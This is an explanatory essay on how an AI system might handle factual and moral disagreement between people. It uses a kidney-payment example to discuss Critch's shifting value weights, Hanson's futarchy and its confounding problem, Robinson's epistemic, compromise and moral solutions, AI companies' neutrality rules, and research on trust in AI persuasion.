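Suppose that the weights on Ann's and Ben's values start out equal. Ann gives a 0.9 chance that at least a thousand people will offer to sell a kidney in the first year, and Ben gives 0.2. More than a thousand do. Ann's new weight is

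0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82

and Ben's is about 0.18. If fewer than a thousand people had come forward, Ann's weight would have fallen to about 0.11 and Ben's would have risen to 0.89. This is the arithmetic of Bayes' rule, but the numbers now measure whose values matter.

The weights shift because Ann and Ben would each agree in advance to a kind of bet. Ann cares most about having influence if many sellers come forward, since she expects that to happen. Ben will give up influence in that case, which he considers unlikely, in return for more influence if few come. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) compares this to two people who bet $100 on the year Michael Jackson was born. His birth year makes no difference to anything else they do, but it now determines who gets the money.

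Critch's main example is a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure the robot will see a red cake, and Bob is 90% sure it will see a green one. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second policy, but a robot that keeps fixed weights on their values would never follow it.

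But this is another spurious agreement. Half a cake each is worth 40 in total, while a whole cake for one person is worth only 30. If Alice and Bob shared the same forecast of the colour, whatever it was, at least one of them would expect 15 or less from the bet and would prefer to cut the cake in half. So the policy that is best by each person's own beliefs fails Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler's test.

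Desai, Critch and Russell, in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), tested the idea in a simulated world where a machine crosses a frozen lake. One party wanted it to reach the first of two goals and believed that its moves always worked. The other party wanted it to reach the second goal and believed that the ice made a fifth of its moves go wrong. The machine headed for the second goal at first. After eight successful moves in a row, which were about six times as likely under the first party's belief as under the second's, it changed course for the first goal. When the researchers put the machine on ice that was in fact slippery, its first move went wrong. The first party had thought this impossible, so the weight on that party's values fell to zero and could never recover.

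Giving more weight to people whose predictions were accurate also gives them more influence over disagreements about values. Suppose the agency next considers doubling the payment. Ann and Ben agree about what this would do, but she values it at +3 and he values it at −5. With equal weights the average is −1, so the system would leave the payment alone. With weights of 0.82 and 0.18 the average is about +1.5, so the system would double it. Ben would be overruled on a question of values because he once underestimated the number of sellers, a mistake that has no bearing on whether payment coerces people.

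Critch acknowledges that people often consider this way of "mixing 'is' and 'ought'" an error. One could interpret the shifting weights as a belief that either Ann or Ben is right about the world and also has the correct values. But nobody has any reason to think that the person with the correct forecasts also has the correct values.

The rule would also tend to favour people with better information. A transplant company with a research department would probably predict the number of sellers better than the sellers would, so it would gain influence at their expense. Critch points out that a policy can be Pareto optimal and still give no weight to one party's interests, so the theorem doesn't determine what the starting weights should be. One reviewer of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* added that people often prefer a fair deal to a Pareto-optimal one that is unfair to them.

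The best argument for shifting weights is that people might not cooperate without them. Critch considers two countries that could share a powerful AI system or race to build rival ones. If each country is confident in its own forecasts, a bet on those forecasts may persuade both to share, and avoiding the race could justify an agreement that rests on opposed beliefs. But the agreement may not last. In the frozen-lake simulations, the losing party's expected reward dropped sharply once the machine shifted away from that party's goal, and Desai and colleagues note that such a party may be tempted to withdraw.

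Ann and Ben live under one law and can't each set up their own kidney system, so this argument has less force for them. They could more sensibly apply the same arithmetic only to their forecasts. If their forecasts started with equal weight, the system could give Ann's later forecasts a weight of 0.82 and Ben's 0.18, while still counting their values equally. Ann's success is evidence about her forecasting, so it would earn her more influence only over the system's predictions.

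### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

Robin Hanson's *Futarchy* proposes a form of government that separates predictions from values in a similar way. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and speculators would then bet on which policies would raise it. If the betting clearly indicated that a proposal would increase welfare, it would become law.

For the kidney proposal, parliament might define an index that rises with each year of life patients gain and falls with each seller who ends up ill or in debt. Traders would then buy and sell two contracts, each paying a dollar per index point ten years later. The exchange would cancel all trades in the first contract if parliament kept the ban, and all trades in the second if it allowed payment. If the first contract traded at $62 and the second at $60, the prices would imply that allowing payment would raise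 the index by two points, and payment would become legal.

Betting has some advantages over asking experts. People who know little have a reason not to bet, because they would lose money, and anyone who spots a mistake in the price can profit by correcting it. Hanson cites orange juice markets that improved on government weather forecasts, and betting markets that consistently beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales.

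The scheme helps less when people disagree about how to classify something. Before anyone can bet, parliament has to decide whether the index should fall when a debtor sells a kidney and recovers completely. Ben would say it should, because the debtor was coerced, and Ann would say it shouldn't. Someone who thinks no benefit can justify buying organs may reject using an index at all.

Conditional prices may also mislead people about a policy's effects. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight compares them to statistics on vitamin D. People with high levels of vitamin D are less likely to die, mostly because they also tend to be richer, thinner and healthier in other ways. Randomised trials suggest the vitamin itself does little. Similarly, a contract's price reflects everything traders would expect to be true if a policy were adopted, including things the policy didn't cause.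 *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made the same objection in 2015.

To see how large the error can be, suppose good and bad economic times are equally likely, and a government is more willing to allow payment in bad times because it needs to save money on dialysis. The numbers are invented.

| | Good times | Bad times |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare if the ban stays | 70 | 40 |
| Welfare if payment is legal | 73 | 43 |
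| Chance that the government allows payment | 20% | 80% |

Payment raises welfare by three points whatever happens to the economy. But if the government allows payment, times are probably bad, so the first contract should trade at 0.2 × 73 + 0.8 × 43 = 49. If the ban stays, times are probably good, so the second contract should trade at 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 40 = 64. Both prices are correct, but someone who simply compared them would conclude that payment lowers welfare by 15 points.

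Hanson considers the problem minor. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, he points out that prices conditional on random decisions would solve it. For example, the government could decide one proposal in a hundred by coin toss, and the exchange could cancel every bet on the other ninety-nine. A coin toss doesn't depend on the economy, so the prices would reflect the policy's effect. But the government would sometimes have to legalise or ban organ sales at random. Honest traders would also tie up their money in bets that the exchange nearly always cancels, while a company that hoped to profit from the law could push up the price at little risk. Letting the market decide wouldn't necessarily help, because its approval of a policy could still reveal traders' private beliefs about the economy.

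No country has tried futarchy, and most trials so far have been in organisations that run on blockchains. MetaDAO has used conditional markets to make decisions since 2023, and in 2025 Optimism, another blockchain project, let play-money markets choose some of its grants. These organisations often skip the vote on values and measure success by the price of their own digital token. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes several ways someone could make a proposal look valuable to the market without creating that value, even when the goal is this simple, and concludes that human reviewers are still necessary. The trials can show whether the markets are easy to manipulate, but they reveal little about how futarchy would handle a moral disagreement, since most token holders already agree that they want the price to go up.

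### Truth, compromise or a moral theory

Both Critch's machine and Hanson's markets need someone to decide which disagreements are about facts. The philosopher Pamela Robinson explains why this matters in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence* (2023). She imagines an AI system that makes decisions for people who disagree, and describes three ways it could proceed.

An epistemic solution aims at the truth and treats people's opinions as evidence. Suppose Alice and Bob want to go to the cinema, but she thinks it is open and he thinks it is closed. If the AI system has no other evidence, it might give each possibility a 50% chance and suggest that they check. If it has conclusive evidence that the cinema is closed, it has no reason to give Alice's opinion any weight.

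A compromise solution aims at a result that is fair or that everyone can accept. For example, if Carla wants to ski on holiday and Dan wants to snorkel, neither is mistaken, so the system should look for a plan that suits them both rather than try to work out who is right.

A moral solution applies a moral theory or principle and largely ignores who disagrees with whom. The system might follow a particular theory, or principles people already share, such as human rights. It might also follow principles people would choose if they didn't know their position in society.

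Robinson thinks factual disagreements usually call for an epistemic solution, which seems right for the prediction phase. Using the midpoint between Ann's 0.7 and Ben's 0.4 can be reasonable if each has some relevant knowledge, but treating them equally isn't enough to make it reasonable. If the trial shows that most sellers are back in debt within a year, the system doesn't have to give any weight to the forecast that turned out to be wrong.

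Moral disagreements are harder, because it isn't obvious which of the three solutions suits them. Emma thinks that she and Fred are obliged to give their holiday money to charity, and Fred thinks they aren't. If there is a truth about this, the system could treat their opinions as evidence and weigh the two possible mistakes. It might tell them to give the money away, since failing in a serious duty would be much worse than being needlessly generous. But popular opinion may be no better a guide to morality than to physics. People may find a compromise easier to accept, though some may still reject it. Robinson concludes that the choice between the three is best understood as a question of moral risk.

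In the kidney dispute, the system could therefore look for the truth about what payment would do, and for a compromise between Ann's and Ben's values. It might, for instance, recommend a waiting period and a ban on sales by people who face eviction. The danger is that people will try to present a factual question as one of values, or the reverse. If Ben is losing the argument about sellers' debts, he may say that it is really a question of values and that he is therefore entitled to a compromise. Ann may insist that coercion is a purely factual matter and that the experts agree with her.

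### What AI companies tell their models

AI companies have begun to write similar distinctions into their rules. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, prefer neutral words to loaded ones, and generally not volunteer its opinions on divisive political issues. This reticence applies mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, as in Anthropic's example of the ethics of abortion. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should generally say so plainly, even if some people won't like it.

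OpenAI takes a similar approach in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Under the December 2025 version, models should take an objective point of view by default, describe the significant positions on a disputed topic fairly, and avoid false balance by giving more attention to positions with better evidence. Both companies revise these documents, so the details may change.

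Under either set of rules, a model could tell Ben that his forecast conflicts with the results of a trial, but it would not normally tell him whether to support payment. The advice about neutral words is useful in the classification phase, because describing the payment as "coercive" would favor Ben's side before the discussion began, and "a voluntary sale" would favor Ann's. The rules are hardest to apply when the evidence is disputed, because the model then has to judge whether the evidence is clear enough for it to state a conclusion.

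People on both sides would also have to believe the model's answers. The experiments on conspiracy theories suggest that many would, since believers often changed their minds when an AI model responded to their specific reasons for believing. In a follow-up published in 2025, Boissin, Costello and colleagues told some participants they were talking to an AI system and others that they were talking to a human expert. The conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories about equally in both groups, so the arguments seem to have mattered more than who appeared to be making them.

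Political questions may be different, because people look for bias. Also in 2025, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge language models' answers to political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats tended to see a left-wing slant, though Republicans saw a stronger one. When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, people saw less of a slant. A Republican who expects a slant may therefore discount a model's report on the minimum wage, much as Ben discounted a trial he thought was too easy to pass.

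Trust is also useful only if the system deserves it. In the British experiments on political persuasion, the models that changed people's opinions the most made many false claims. If Ann and Ben want an AI system to report on the kidney trial, they should choose its sources together beforehand, and each should be able to check its figures against the original records. Ben would then have some reason to accept a finding he didn't like, and a way to show any error if he still doubted it.
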